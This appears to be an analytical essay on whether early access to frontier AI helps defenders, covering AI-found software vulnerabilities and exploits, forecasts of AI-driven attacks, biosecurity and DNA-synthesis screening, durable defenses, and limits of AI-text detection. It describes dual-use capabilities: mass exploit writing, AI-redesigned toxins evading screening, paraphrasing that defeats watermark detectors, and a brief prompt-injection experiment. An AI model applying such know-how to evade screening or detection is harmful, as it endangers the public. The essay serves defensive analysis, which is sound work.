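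The organizations that searched their own software did better. Anthropic said in May that its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, but it did not say how many they had fixed. The partners' own releases are better evidence of fixes. Mozilla made 271 fixes, and Palo Alto's May release covered 75 issues under 26 public vulnerability records, when it usually publishes five or fewer records a month. Palo Alto had already updated the cloud services it runs, but its other customers still had to install the patches.

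Microsoft had released more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, including nearly 1,100 that month, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025. Hackaday credits AI tools for the increase, but the count doesn't separate fixes that came from early-access models from those that came from models anyone could use. It shows that a large company can turn many more findings into patches within a year.

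OpenAI's programs have less outside confirmation. Its Trusted Access for Cyber gives approved defenders models with fewer restrictions on security work. Palo Alto was using one of these models, GPT-5.5-Cyber, by May. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* dates the model's preview to May and its full limited release to June.

OpenAI runs these efforts together with its code-scanning tools under the name Daybreak. OpenAI says human reviewers marked more than 70,000 findings from its Codex Security tool as fixed, across more than 30,000 codebases. That total isn't comparable to the much smaller number of fixes recorded for Glasswing's open-source work, because it includes findings of any importance and relies on the reviewers' own reports of what was fixed.

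On August 10, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two levels of access and a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI said the model had helped find two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Google has fixed one of them, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*, so at least one result has outside confirmation.

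In October, OpenAI used an unreleased cyber model to search the Linux kernel. It says the search found 2,300 possible bugs and reproduced 1,700 of them. The model wrote 948 working exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the machine, and the search cost about $1.2 million. OpenAI has begun sending the kernel's maintainers reports and patches, starting with the most critical. The search took ten days, but the maintainers will need far longer to review the results.

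### How the spring forecasts turned out

In spring 2026, several people with early access or long experience in security predicted how much time defenders had. The predictions were about different events, so the same evidence can't settle all of them.

Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, who thought open-weight models would take about six months to catch up at finding bugs. In its *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity*, Palo Alto Networks expected models with strong hacking skills to be commonplace within six months. A month later, the company said organizations had three to five months before AI-driven exploits would start to become the norm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that Chinese models would equal Mythos in six to twelve months, according to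 PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities*.

| Forecast | Date made | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Stamos: open-weight models catch up at finding bugs | April | About October 2026 |
| Palo Alto: strong hacking models become commonplace | April | By October 2026 |
| Palo Alto: AI-driven exploits start to become the norm | May 13 | Mid-August to mid-October 2026 |
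| Amodei: Chinese models equal Mythos | May 5 | November 2026 to May 2027 |

Palo Alto's May forecast of when AI-driven attacks would increase was about right. In August, the company's researchers thought the forecast was about to come true, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CyberScoop's *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* reports that they were soon seeing the "early waves" of such attacks. In one, an attacker used AI agents to exploit 50 applications and other weaknesses at a single company in under ten hours. Palo Alto estimated that this would once have taken at least ten days.

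Palo Alto sells protection against these attacks and was judging its own forecast, but others saw a similar change. The FBI warned in November that attackers had been using ARTEX, a freely available system of AI hacking agents, since at least August. Their targets included healthcare, energy and government organizations.

In late August, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing office printers. Infobae reports that security researchers used AI to build working exploits within a day of the flaws becoming public. Four days later, an attacker who had probably also used AI was attacking hundreds of organizations. AI agents have also broken into a medical imaging application through a previously unknown flaw, after a day of failed attempts, according to *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026).

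The overall counts are less clear. Google recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly average rose by about two thirds. Google says it is possible that attackers are using AI to exploit published patches. In Open Source Security (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck says the number of exploited vulnerabilities did not grow in the first half of the year. Both could be right if most of the increase came in the summer, and the two organizations may also count differently.

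AI-driven exploits had not become the norm by the autumn, at least relative to the number of flaws. Attackers were known to be exploiting only one of the nearly 1,100 flaws that Microsoft fixed in November. About 95,000 vulnerabilities received public records during the year, and the US government added only around 200 to its list of exploited vulnerabilities.

The evidence on Stamos's forecast is mixed. In June, Axios reported that some open models were finding bugs about as well as Mythos. But in Echo's later comparison of three models, GLM-5.3 produced far fewer validated findings than Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.1. By October, open-weight models could find and exploit serious flaws cheaply, but had not clearly caught up with frontier models.

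It is too early to judge Amodei's forecast, which runs until May 2027. Mythos was unusually strong for its date, so matching it may take longer than the average lag. One recent test suggests the gap is small for some tasks. The testing company Vals had models attack simulated company networks. An open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks and OpenAI's best restricted model completed 81%, according to the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*.

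Some attackers didn't have to wait for open-weight models. The exploit_agent server used several frontier models as well as ones running locally, and criminals sell access to stolen AI accounts. These attackers still had to get around AI companies' safeguards, but their lag was shorter than the one between frontier and open-weight models.

Frontier models also kept improving. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations to revisit their risk assessments after OpenAI's Astra models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network, according to Help Net Security.

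### Who gains least from early access

Many of the reports go to volunteer maintainers who don't have the staff to handle them. The OpenSSL team used to receive about nine security reports and inquiries a month, but by August it was getting roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

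Even a well-run project can struggle to keep up with bug reports. When curl received Anthropic's 45 reports in November, Stenberg filed them over several days to spare his team, and 11 of the bugs were still open when he wrote about them. Other projects have only a few unpaid maintainers, and some have none, so a correct report may not reach anyone who can fix the flaw.

The Atlantic Council argues that efforts to secure open-source software are likely to fail if they find flaws without considering whether projects can respond. Glasswing's figures support this, since it found new flaws much faster than maintainers fixed them.

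Companies and governments have started to pay for repairs. IBM and Red Hat announced a $5 billion effort involving 20,000 engineers, and Chainguard, which supplies secure versions of open-source software, committed $50 million and 100 engineers. OpenAI's Patch the Planet project helps more than 30 open-source projects fix the flaws found in their code, ITPro reports. Anthropic says it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed. By November, these efforts had not visibly sped up repairs of the flaws Glasswing found, which were still being fixed at a rate of about 100 a month.

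The evidence on small organizations is less direct. Most of them can't use early access because they aren't admitted or have no security staff, so they depend on their suppliers to find and fix flaws. Palo Alto acknowledges that many organizations lack the capacity or expertise to follow all its advice in the time available, though it sells a service to help them.

How much a small organization benefits depends largely on who installs its updates. A clinic that keeps its records in a cloud service is protected as soon as the provider updates its servers. A clinic that ran its own software and relied on a technician's monthly visit could easily have failed to update in the four days between the PaperCut disclosure and the mass attack.

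## Does a lead in AI help against biological attack?

A lead in AI helps less against biological attack than against hacking. A software company can send a fix to every copy of its browser within days. A vaccine has to go through months of trials, and then someone has to manufacture it and inject it into millions of people. A better model can speed up some of that work, but much of it is physical and would still take time.

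### Why biological attack is closer to a threshold harm

The biology is the main obstacle for someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen in private, and a defender's better model doesn't make it harder. In the contest function, the defender's strength hardly matters until the pathogen is spreading.

The number of people who fall ill after a pathogen is released depends on how well society responds, so the harm is still partly a contest between attackers and defenders. But defenders start the response much later than they would in software. They can search their own code the day they get a new model, because the flaws are already there, but they can't design a vaccine against a new pathogen until they know what it is. A six-month lead in AI therefore gives them a better design tool when someone notices the outbreak, but not a six-month head start on the vaccine.

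Known pathogens are a partial exception, because governments can develop and stockpile vaccines against them in advance. Even for these, the lead only affects how early the work can begin, as in a one-time window.

A single failure can also do far more harm than in most hacking. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* notes that a biosecurity system could work 99.9% of the time and still fail catastrophically if one competent attacker found the gap. Pilz and colleagues think the spread of models in fields that strongly favor offense, such as biotechnology, may pose an unacceptable risk, and they want governments to prepare ways of restricting such capabilities early. Toner's objection to nonproliferation also applies here, because a fixed capability gets cheaper every year.

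### Which parts of the response AI can speed up

Covid-19 shows how long a fast response takes. The table lists the steps from design to production of the vaccine made by the American company Moderna, with dates from the company's announcements.

| Stage | Time taken for Covid-19 | Where AI could help |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | About a month from the first known illnesses to a published genome | Spotting unusual illnesses or genetic material sooner |
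| Design | 2 days | Designing vaccines against unfamiliar pathogens |
| First doses and laboratory checks | 63 days | Planning experiments and interpreting results |
| Trials in people | 9 months | Finding volunteers and analyzing data |
| Production | 3 more months to supply the US government's first 100 million doses | Finding faults and planning output |
| Delivery | After a year of vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose | Planning routes and supplies |

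US regulators authorized Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine 342 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Designing the vaccine took two days, so if AI had designed it instantly, authorization would still have taken 340 days. Moderna had already saved time by starting production before the trials ended.

The two-day design depended on years of earlier research into related coronaviruses. Such research might not exist for an unfamiliar pathogen, and AI could then save much more time. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* describes two ways AI could help. Designed proteins can capture a pathogen so that a test can detect it, and they can bind to the surface of a virus as a possible treatment. Researchers have already made such binders against influenza and the virus that causes Covid-19.

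AI is less reliable at running a research program. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records behind 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next step. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratories' own decisions. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Their responses to one-sentence hints suggested that they often had the necessary knowledge but failed to apply it. The test is small, and Gamow Labs, the company that produced it, ran each model only once per task. Still, the results suggest that scientists can't yet hand over the laboratory stage to AI.

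Trials are the hardest stage to shorten. Moderna's volunteers received their second dose four weeks after the first, and their immune systems then needed time to respond. To measure protection, researchers had to wait until enough volunteers had caught the disease. Software can speed up recruitment and analysis, but it can't remove those waits.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccine development, wants to have a vaccine ready for use within 100 days of identifying a pathogen. Even that could be too slow on its own. If infections doubled every week and nothing slowed them, 50 infections would become about a million in 100 days. Noticing the outbreak two weeks earlier would cut that number by three quarters, while saving two days of vaccine design would cut it by less than a fifth.

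### Defenses that work against many pathogens

Vaccines and tests for a particular genetic sequence usually work for only one pathogen or a few close relatives. If an attacker uses something else, defenders have to develop new ones. Other defenses don't depend on knowing the pathogen in advance. Toner lists several of these as ways to use the adaptation buffer, including stockpiles of protective equipment, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs and better disease monitoring. She says she is not an expert in biosecurity and offers them only as examples.

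| Defense | Why it works against many pathogens | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | A respirator filters particles whatever they contain | People need to have one that fits, and wear it |
| Cleaner indoor air | Ventilation and filters remove airborne germs of any kind | Refitting buildings is slow, and it does little against spread through food, water or touch |
| Broad-spectrum drugs | They act on something that many pathogens share | Few exist, and a pathogen may be resistant |
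| Early-warning surveillance | It can look for any unusual illness or genetic material | It only gives a warning, and someone has to act on it |

Protective equipment and cleaner air don't need to be perfect to stop an outbreak. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. The outbreak shrinks if that number falls below one. A measure that prevents 45% of infections cuts it to 1.65, so the outbreak still grows. Two such measures, if they work independently, cut it to about 0.9, and the outbreak dies out. If each infected person would normally infect 12 others, the same two measures would cut that number only to about 3.6. They would slow the outbreak and give other defenses time, but they wouldn't end it.

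These defenses suit a one-time window because defenders can install them before an attack, and most don't depend on having better AI than the attacker. An air filter has to be replaced when it wears out, but it works just as well after attackers get a better AI model.

Some of these defenses would hold up better than others against a more capable designer. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* warns that AI could help create variants that evade current diagnostic tests, and that more stable proteins might last longer in the environment. Surveillance that sequences everything in a sample is harder to evade than a test for one known germ, although someone still has to recognize that an unfamiliar sequence is dangerous. Drugs would probably hold up worst of the four, because a pathogen may lack the feature they act on. Respirators and filters depend much less on the pathogen's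 biology.

The bigger difficulty is that few places have fully installed these defenses. Refitting a country's schools, hospitals and offices would take years, while the lag lasts months. Governments would have to start long before a frontier model had the capability they feared, and pay for protection against an attack that might never come. Some of the spending would be useful even without an attack, since cleaner air also reduces ordinary respiratory disease.

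### DNA-synthesis screening as a mixed case

Researchers often order DNA from companies that make it to specification. Many of these companies check orders for genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and they may also check who the customer is. This practice, called DNA-synthesis screening, can stop an attack at the point where a design on a computer has to become physical material, and it doesn't depend on knowing which AI model the customer used.

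Most screening software compares an order with known dangerous sequences, so it could miss a dangerous protein whose sequence looks unfamiliar. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to worry about this in 2023. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, he and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used AI to produce thousands of altered versions of a toxin. They aimed to change its sequence while keeping its structure and the parts responsible for its effect, which they compared to paraphrasing a sentence.

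Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues found that screening software could not reliably detect proteins redesigned with open-source AI tools (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, *Science*, October 2025). The study tested sequences on computers, so it did not show that the redesigned proteins would have worked.

The researchers called the discovery a biological "zero day" and handled it like a serious software flaw, using procedures borrowed from computer emergency response teams. They first told a small group that could help repair the screening software, and kept the details confidential while that group worked. The developers updated their tools and deployed the new versions before publication. The updates greatly improved detection of the redesigned proteins most likely to have kept their function.

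In a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested the repair on a harder task, giving four updated tools only fragments of the redesigned genes. Two performed robustly without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. Separate laboratory work with harmless proteins also suggested that it is hard to change a protein enough to evade the updated software with current design tools while keeping the protein functional. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell DNA or screening software, so they have an interest in showing that screening works. But they also state that it would fail against design tools able to make working proteins with very little resemblance to natural ones.

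The alternative is to screen for what a sequence does. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that this is feasible because working proteins must obey physical and chemical constraints that a model can learn, even though the number of possible sequences is vast. It proposes starting with toxins, the easiest case, and then moving on to the more complicated ways pathogens cause disease. Wittmann and colleagues report that work on such tools is at an early stage and that none is ready for use. They also doubt that a very short sequence always contains enough information to reveal its function, so a screener may need to look at the rest of the order and at the customer.

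As design tools improve, defenders therefore have to keep updating the software that recognizes dangerous sequences. Early access to those tools would help them do it. Checking customers, keeping records and making every supplier take part depend much less on who has the better AI, so these measures are closer to lasting protection, provided they cover the whole market.

Screening of synthetic DNA orders is still far from complete. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a new screening policy, 15 months after the deadline in the president's executive order. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders with government-verified software, check their customers and report suspicious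 orders. Under the same policy, benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorized.

The policy does not cover private buyers, and it takes full effect only in October 2027. That 11-month wait is already longer than the measured lag of four to seven months, even without counting the delay before the policy appeared. One country also cannot close every gap. ChinaTalk reports that about 34% of the world's DNA-synthesis providers are in China, and one supplier with weak checks can undo the work of the rest. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. She thinks American rules could also spread abroad if foreign suppliers have to follow them to sell in the United States.

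*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the goals for 2030 of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those did it well, 72% of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order. Screening would then usually catch an attacker who chose a supplier at random, but not one who knew which suppliers to avoid. The goals therefore also include keeping attackers uncertain enough about which suppliers might let an order through.

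### How near the threshold is

AI might help a novice make a known pathogen or an expert make a new one. The best direct evidence concerns novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

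The participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their tasks included growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Together these tasks modeled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff gave safety training but no technical help, and the participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

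| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the second came close. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, significantly more than the 62.5% in the other group. The AI group also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the real effect could have been anything from a modest hindrance to a large benefit.

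The trial had limited power to detect a real difference because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out some difficult parts of a real project, including getting materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate tasks. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but weak evidence that the models gave no help.

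One explanation for the result is that laboratory work needs tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show the hand movements. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the RAND think tank, published another explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They went through the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice.

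Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people in the AI group had used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt at the DNA task. Twelve people completed the task, which is 41% of that group. The original analysis had counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, which gives a success rate of only 21% and seems to point to a lack of manual skill. But many of the 56 had requested a mixture of right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Some of the people outside the group of 29 might have failed at the bench even with the right materials and method, so 41% is an upper estimate of novices' success rate at the practical step.

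According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mid-2025 models made. Newer models also cope better with poorly worded questions, which matters for novices who don't know what to ask. The trial therefore probably understates how much current models could help, though only another trial could show by how much.

AI looks more dangerous in written tests than in laboratory studies. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes a 322-question test on troubleshooting virology experiments. Experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while the latest AI models alone scored 55% to 61%. Novices using AI scored only 28%, so they missed out on much of the models' knowledge. Better models may narrow this gap by asking users useful questions and pointing out their mistakes.

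In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. They acted before the evidence was conclusive, and their decisions don't establish that a novice could succeed. If a frontier model did become able to provide that help, an open-weight model without the companies' safeguards could follow within months, judging by the measured lag.

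### Why the lag may not cover specialized models

The lag figures describe general models, which are expensive to train. Pilz and colleagues warn that some dangerous biological capabilities may come from specialized models that need little computing power, such as one that predicts how a virus's proteins interact with its host. They note that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth as much computing power to train as GPT-3. If GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train, a thousandth of that is $4,600, which a university department or a determined individual could afford.

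A small group that can already pay for the training doesn't have to wait years for computing to get cheaper, which removes the main reason for a lag. The data and expertise may still be hard to get, but a leading AI company's larger budget gives it less of an advantage. Sometimes there is no lag. The tools in the 2025 *Science* study were already open source, so defenders had no period of exclusive access in which to repair the screening software, and they were safe only if nobody tried the same thing first.

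Pilz and colleagues still expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general models. A specialized tool may produce a design that a novice can't evaluate or make in the laboratory. General models could make this easier by explaining the tools and helping people use them. The release of a capable open-weight model could therefore make specialized tools more dangerous even if the tools had not changed.

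## Which protections last, and which must be renewed with each new model?

An air filter works just as well after attackers get a better AI model, but developers have to keep updating the software that screens DNA orders. The filter is structural hardening, a change that removes or narrows a route of attack regardless of the attacker's skill. The screening software is closer to detection, which works by recognizing attacks or AI-made content and so depends on how well attackers disguise them.

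Defenders can test whether a protection will last by leaving it unchanged and giving the attacker a better model. If the failure rate stays the same, the protection is structural and should last. If it rises, defenders will have to renew the protection with each new model.

Anthropic ran a similar test on Firefox's JavaScript engine. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. The browser code was the same, so Opus 4.6 had been stopped mostly by the difficulty of the task, not by a barrier that would also stop a more capable model.

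Carlini and colleagues expect defenses to weaken if they work by making an attack tedious, because a model running at large scale gets through tedious steps quickly. They expect hard barriers to stay useful, such as a Linux feature that places the kernel's contents at random locations in memory, so that an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know where to aim. But an attacker who finds a second flaw that reveals the locations can get past this feature, and Mythos did so in at least one of its exploits.

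The test covers one route of attack at a time, so a protection can pass it while a better model finds another way into the same system.

### Memory-safe programming languages

Most operating systems and browsers use the programming languages C and C++. In these languages, a small mistake can let a program write outside the memory set aside for a piece of data, or use memory it has already released. Attackers can often use these mistakes to take control of the program. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java prevent most of them. Rust's compiler rejects code that could misuse memory in certain ways, and the running program checks for other errors and stops if it finds one.

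Google began moving new Android code to memory-safe languages around 2019 and left most of the old code in place. The table combines percentages from Google (2024) with counts from Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024). The 2025 figure comes from *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025).

| Year | Memory-safety flaws in Android | Share of all Android vulnerabilities |
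|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2024 | 36 (projected) | 24% |
| 2025 | – | below 20% |

Memory-safety flaws in Android fell by 84% in five years. If the counts and percentages cover the same flaws, other kinds of vulnerability rose from about 70 to about 114 a year. Android was growing during this time, so the rise doesn't mean that its other code got worse. But it does show that memory-safe languages don't prevent other kinds of attack.

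The count fell even though most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages. Google explains that most flaws are in new or recently changed code, and that the number left in old code falls exponentially as people find and fix them. If a flaw lasts 2.5 years on average, five-year-old code has e^−2, or about a seventh, as many flaws per line as new code. The longer average lifetime found in a study of open-source software gives a little under a third. So once developers stop adding memory-safety flaws, the number remaining falls even if no one rewrites the old code.

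This part of the decline may not last once attackers have a better model, which can find flaws that earlier searches missed. For example, Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash machines over the internet.

The new Rust code is a more durable protection because most memory-safety flaws never get into it. Vander Stoep reports one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, which Google fixed before any public release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. One case is too few for a precise rate, but even the top of the 95% interval is about 1.1 per million, some 900 times lower than the C and C++ rate. The true gap may be smaller because researchers have had less time to find flaws in the Rust code.

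Memory-safe languages fail mainly where programmers switch off some of the checks, which they sometimes have to do to control hardware. About 4% of Android's Rust code, or 200,000 lines, is in these "unsafe" blocks. If that code were as flawed as C, it would contain about 200 memory-safety flaws. Google's near miss was in unsafe code, but a separate protection would have stopped anyone from exploiting it. Android's memory allocator had put off-limits areas around the data, so writing past the end crashed the program instead of corrupting its memory.

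Mythos also found a flaw in a memory-safe program that isolates cloud customers who share a computer. The flaw was in the program's unsafe code, and a customer could have used it to crash the shared machine, but Mythos could not turn it into a working exploit. A better model might, so defenders still need to search the unsafe code repeatedly.

Switching to memory-safe languages is also slow, and Android's improvement took years. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA found in 2024 that more than half of critical open-source projects used memory-unsafe languages.

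### Phishing-resistant login

An attacker can steal a password or a texted code by getting the victim to type it into a convincing fake website, then immediately using it on the real one. Passkeys and physical security keys prevent this. The user's device holds a secret key for each website and uses it to sign a one-time request from that site. The signature is tied to the site's real address, so a signature made for a fake site doesn't work on the real one.

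A better model can write a more persuasive phishing message, but if an account requires a security key, nothing the victim types into the fake site is enough for the attacker to log in. Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring the keys in early 2017. That was before AI-written phishing, but the protection didn't depend on employees recognizing a fake message.

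Other kinds of two-factor login are weaker. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) lists bypassing two-factor login among the tasks for which attackers have used AI.

Attackers can sometimes bypass security keys. A caller might persuade a help desk to register a new key, or malicious software might take over a session after the user has logged in. Guo and colleagues cite studies reporting a 260% rise in voice phishing since ChatGPT came into use, though AI may not have caused all of it. A flaw in the website's own code can also let an attacker log in without the key. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos found ways to log in to some web applications without a password or a second code.

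### Formally verified software

Formal verification uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program meets a written specification on every possible input, whereas testing shows only that it works on the inputs someone has tried. If the proof and its assumptions hold, no attacker can find an input that breaks the specification, however good their model is.

Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos found weaknesses in some of the world's most popular cryptography libraries, including one kind that would let an attacker forge certificates. The encryption methods were sound, but the programmers had made errors in putting them into code. Verification, which proves that the code correctly carries out the method, would have ruled out those errors.

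Verification fails when the specification leaves out something important, when an assumption about the hardware is wrong, or when the attacker gets in through unverified software. A better model is more likely to find these gaps, but it can't break the property the proof covers.

Formal verification takes so much labor that few developers use it widely. One of the best-known examples is seL4, the small core of an operating system. Its original proof, finished in 2009, covered about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly 20 person-years. At the same rate, verifying Android's five million lines of Rust would take more than 11,000 person-years. AI could make writing proofs much less work, and a computer can check each proof, so developers don't need to trust the model that wrote it.

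### Malware and phishing filters

Antivirus software compares files with known malware and watches for suspicious behavior. Email filters check the sender, the links, the wording and whether many people have received the same message. Both look for signs of an attack, which attackers can try to remove.

AI makes this easier. Guo and colleagues cite research in which AI-written ransomware and some other types of malware evaded detection more than 70% of the time on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. A single figure doesn't show how much a better model would help. The earlier prompt-injection experiment is better evidence of that, because the Gemini Flash models resisted attacks from the stronger Gemini 4 Argon in far fewer scenarios than they resisted attacks from each other.

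Some signs of an attack are harder to remove than others. A model can rewrite ransomware so that its code doesn't match anything in a scanner's database, but the program still has to lock the victim's files. A filter that detects many files suddenly becoming unreadable should therefore last longer than one that detects familiar code.

Detection can become an arms race because attackers can often test a disguise before using it. They run their malware or message through the available filters, change whatever the filters flag, and repeat until it passes. Defenders then collect examples of the new disguise and update the filters, and the attackers start again. A better model speeds up this cycle for both sides, so neither gains a lasting advantage from it. Rewording a message does not help against a security key, because the key's check doesn't depend on the wording.

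### Can detectors recognize AI-written text?

Bernardi and colleagues list tools that detect AI-made content among the defenses against election interference. Such tools could also help find fake accounts or flag AI-written phishing. Whether they keep working depends partly on how closely AI text can resemble human text.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, found a mathematical limit on any detector:

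AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human text. A detector that scores texts at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1.

Total variation distance (TV) measures how different AI text is from human text. It is the largest difference, across all possible sets of texts, between the probability that an AI text belongs to the set and the probability that a human text does. TV is 0 if AI and human writers produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

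The limit follows from this definition. A detector flags some set of texts, so the share of AI texts it catches can exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most TV. The formula is the area under the curve that plots the highest possible catch rate against the false-alarm rate.

If TV is 0.2, the highest possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts could then catch at most 21% of AI texts. Catching 90% at that false-alarm rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

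The limit applies however good the detector's own model is, so if AI text became nearly identical to human text, a defender with a more advanced model still could not detect it reliably. Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that better models would reduce total variation (TV), a measure of the difference between AI and human text, and found that larger versions of GPT-2 had a lower estimated TV than smaller ones. They also showed that paraphrasing can hide AI text. One detector looked for a watermark, a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words. Repeated paraphrasing cut the share of AI text it caught from 99.3% to 9.7%, at a 1% false-alarm rate.

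#### More samples can restore detection

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the limit is too pessimistic when a detector can examine several texts from the same source, because small differences add up. As long as the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is above zero, enough independent samples make reliable detection possible in principle.

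Suppose a detector flags 60% of AI posts and 40% of human posts, which is possible when the total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of posts is 0.2. The detector classifies an account as AI-run if it flags more than half of the account's posts.

| Independent posts per account | AI accounts caught | Human accounts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

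The number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/TV², so halving TV to 0.1 would require about four times as many posts. In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, giving a simple detector two passages instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Paraphrasing still reduced detection performance by about 15%, but longer texts made up for some of the loss.

The reply helps most with accounts that post often. Even then, posts from one account tend to resemble each other, so each new one adds less information than an independent sample would. An attacker can also spread messages across many accounts, and someone who receives a single phishing email may have only that email to judge.

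#### What newer tests show

By 2026, better models had not made ordinary AI text indistinguishable from human text, and the best detectors were doing much better than the 2023 argument might suggest. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked general AI models to identify the author of a text from a simple prompt. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts while wrongly flagging one of 9,687 human texts. The difference between those rates can't exceed the total variation distance (TV), so TV for that collection must have been about 0.97 or more.

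More capable models were also better detectors. On a smaller sample that gave equal weight to each combination of human or AI ideas and human or AI wording, accuracy at identifying the source of both rose from 27% for GPT-4o (2024) to 59% for GPT-5.2 (2025) and 91% for Claude Fable 5.2. The best open-weight model reached 63%. Across 61 models, detection accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with general capability. These results support a standing advantage for defenders with frontier models, at least when writers aren't trying hard to evade detection. One of the researchers works for Pangram, which sells a detector, but the general models did about as well as Pangram's product.

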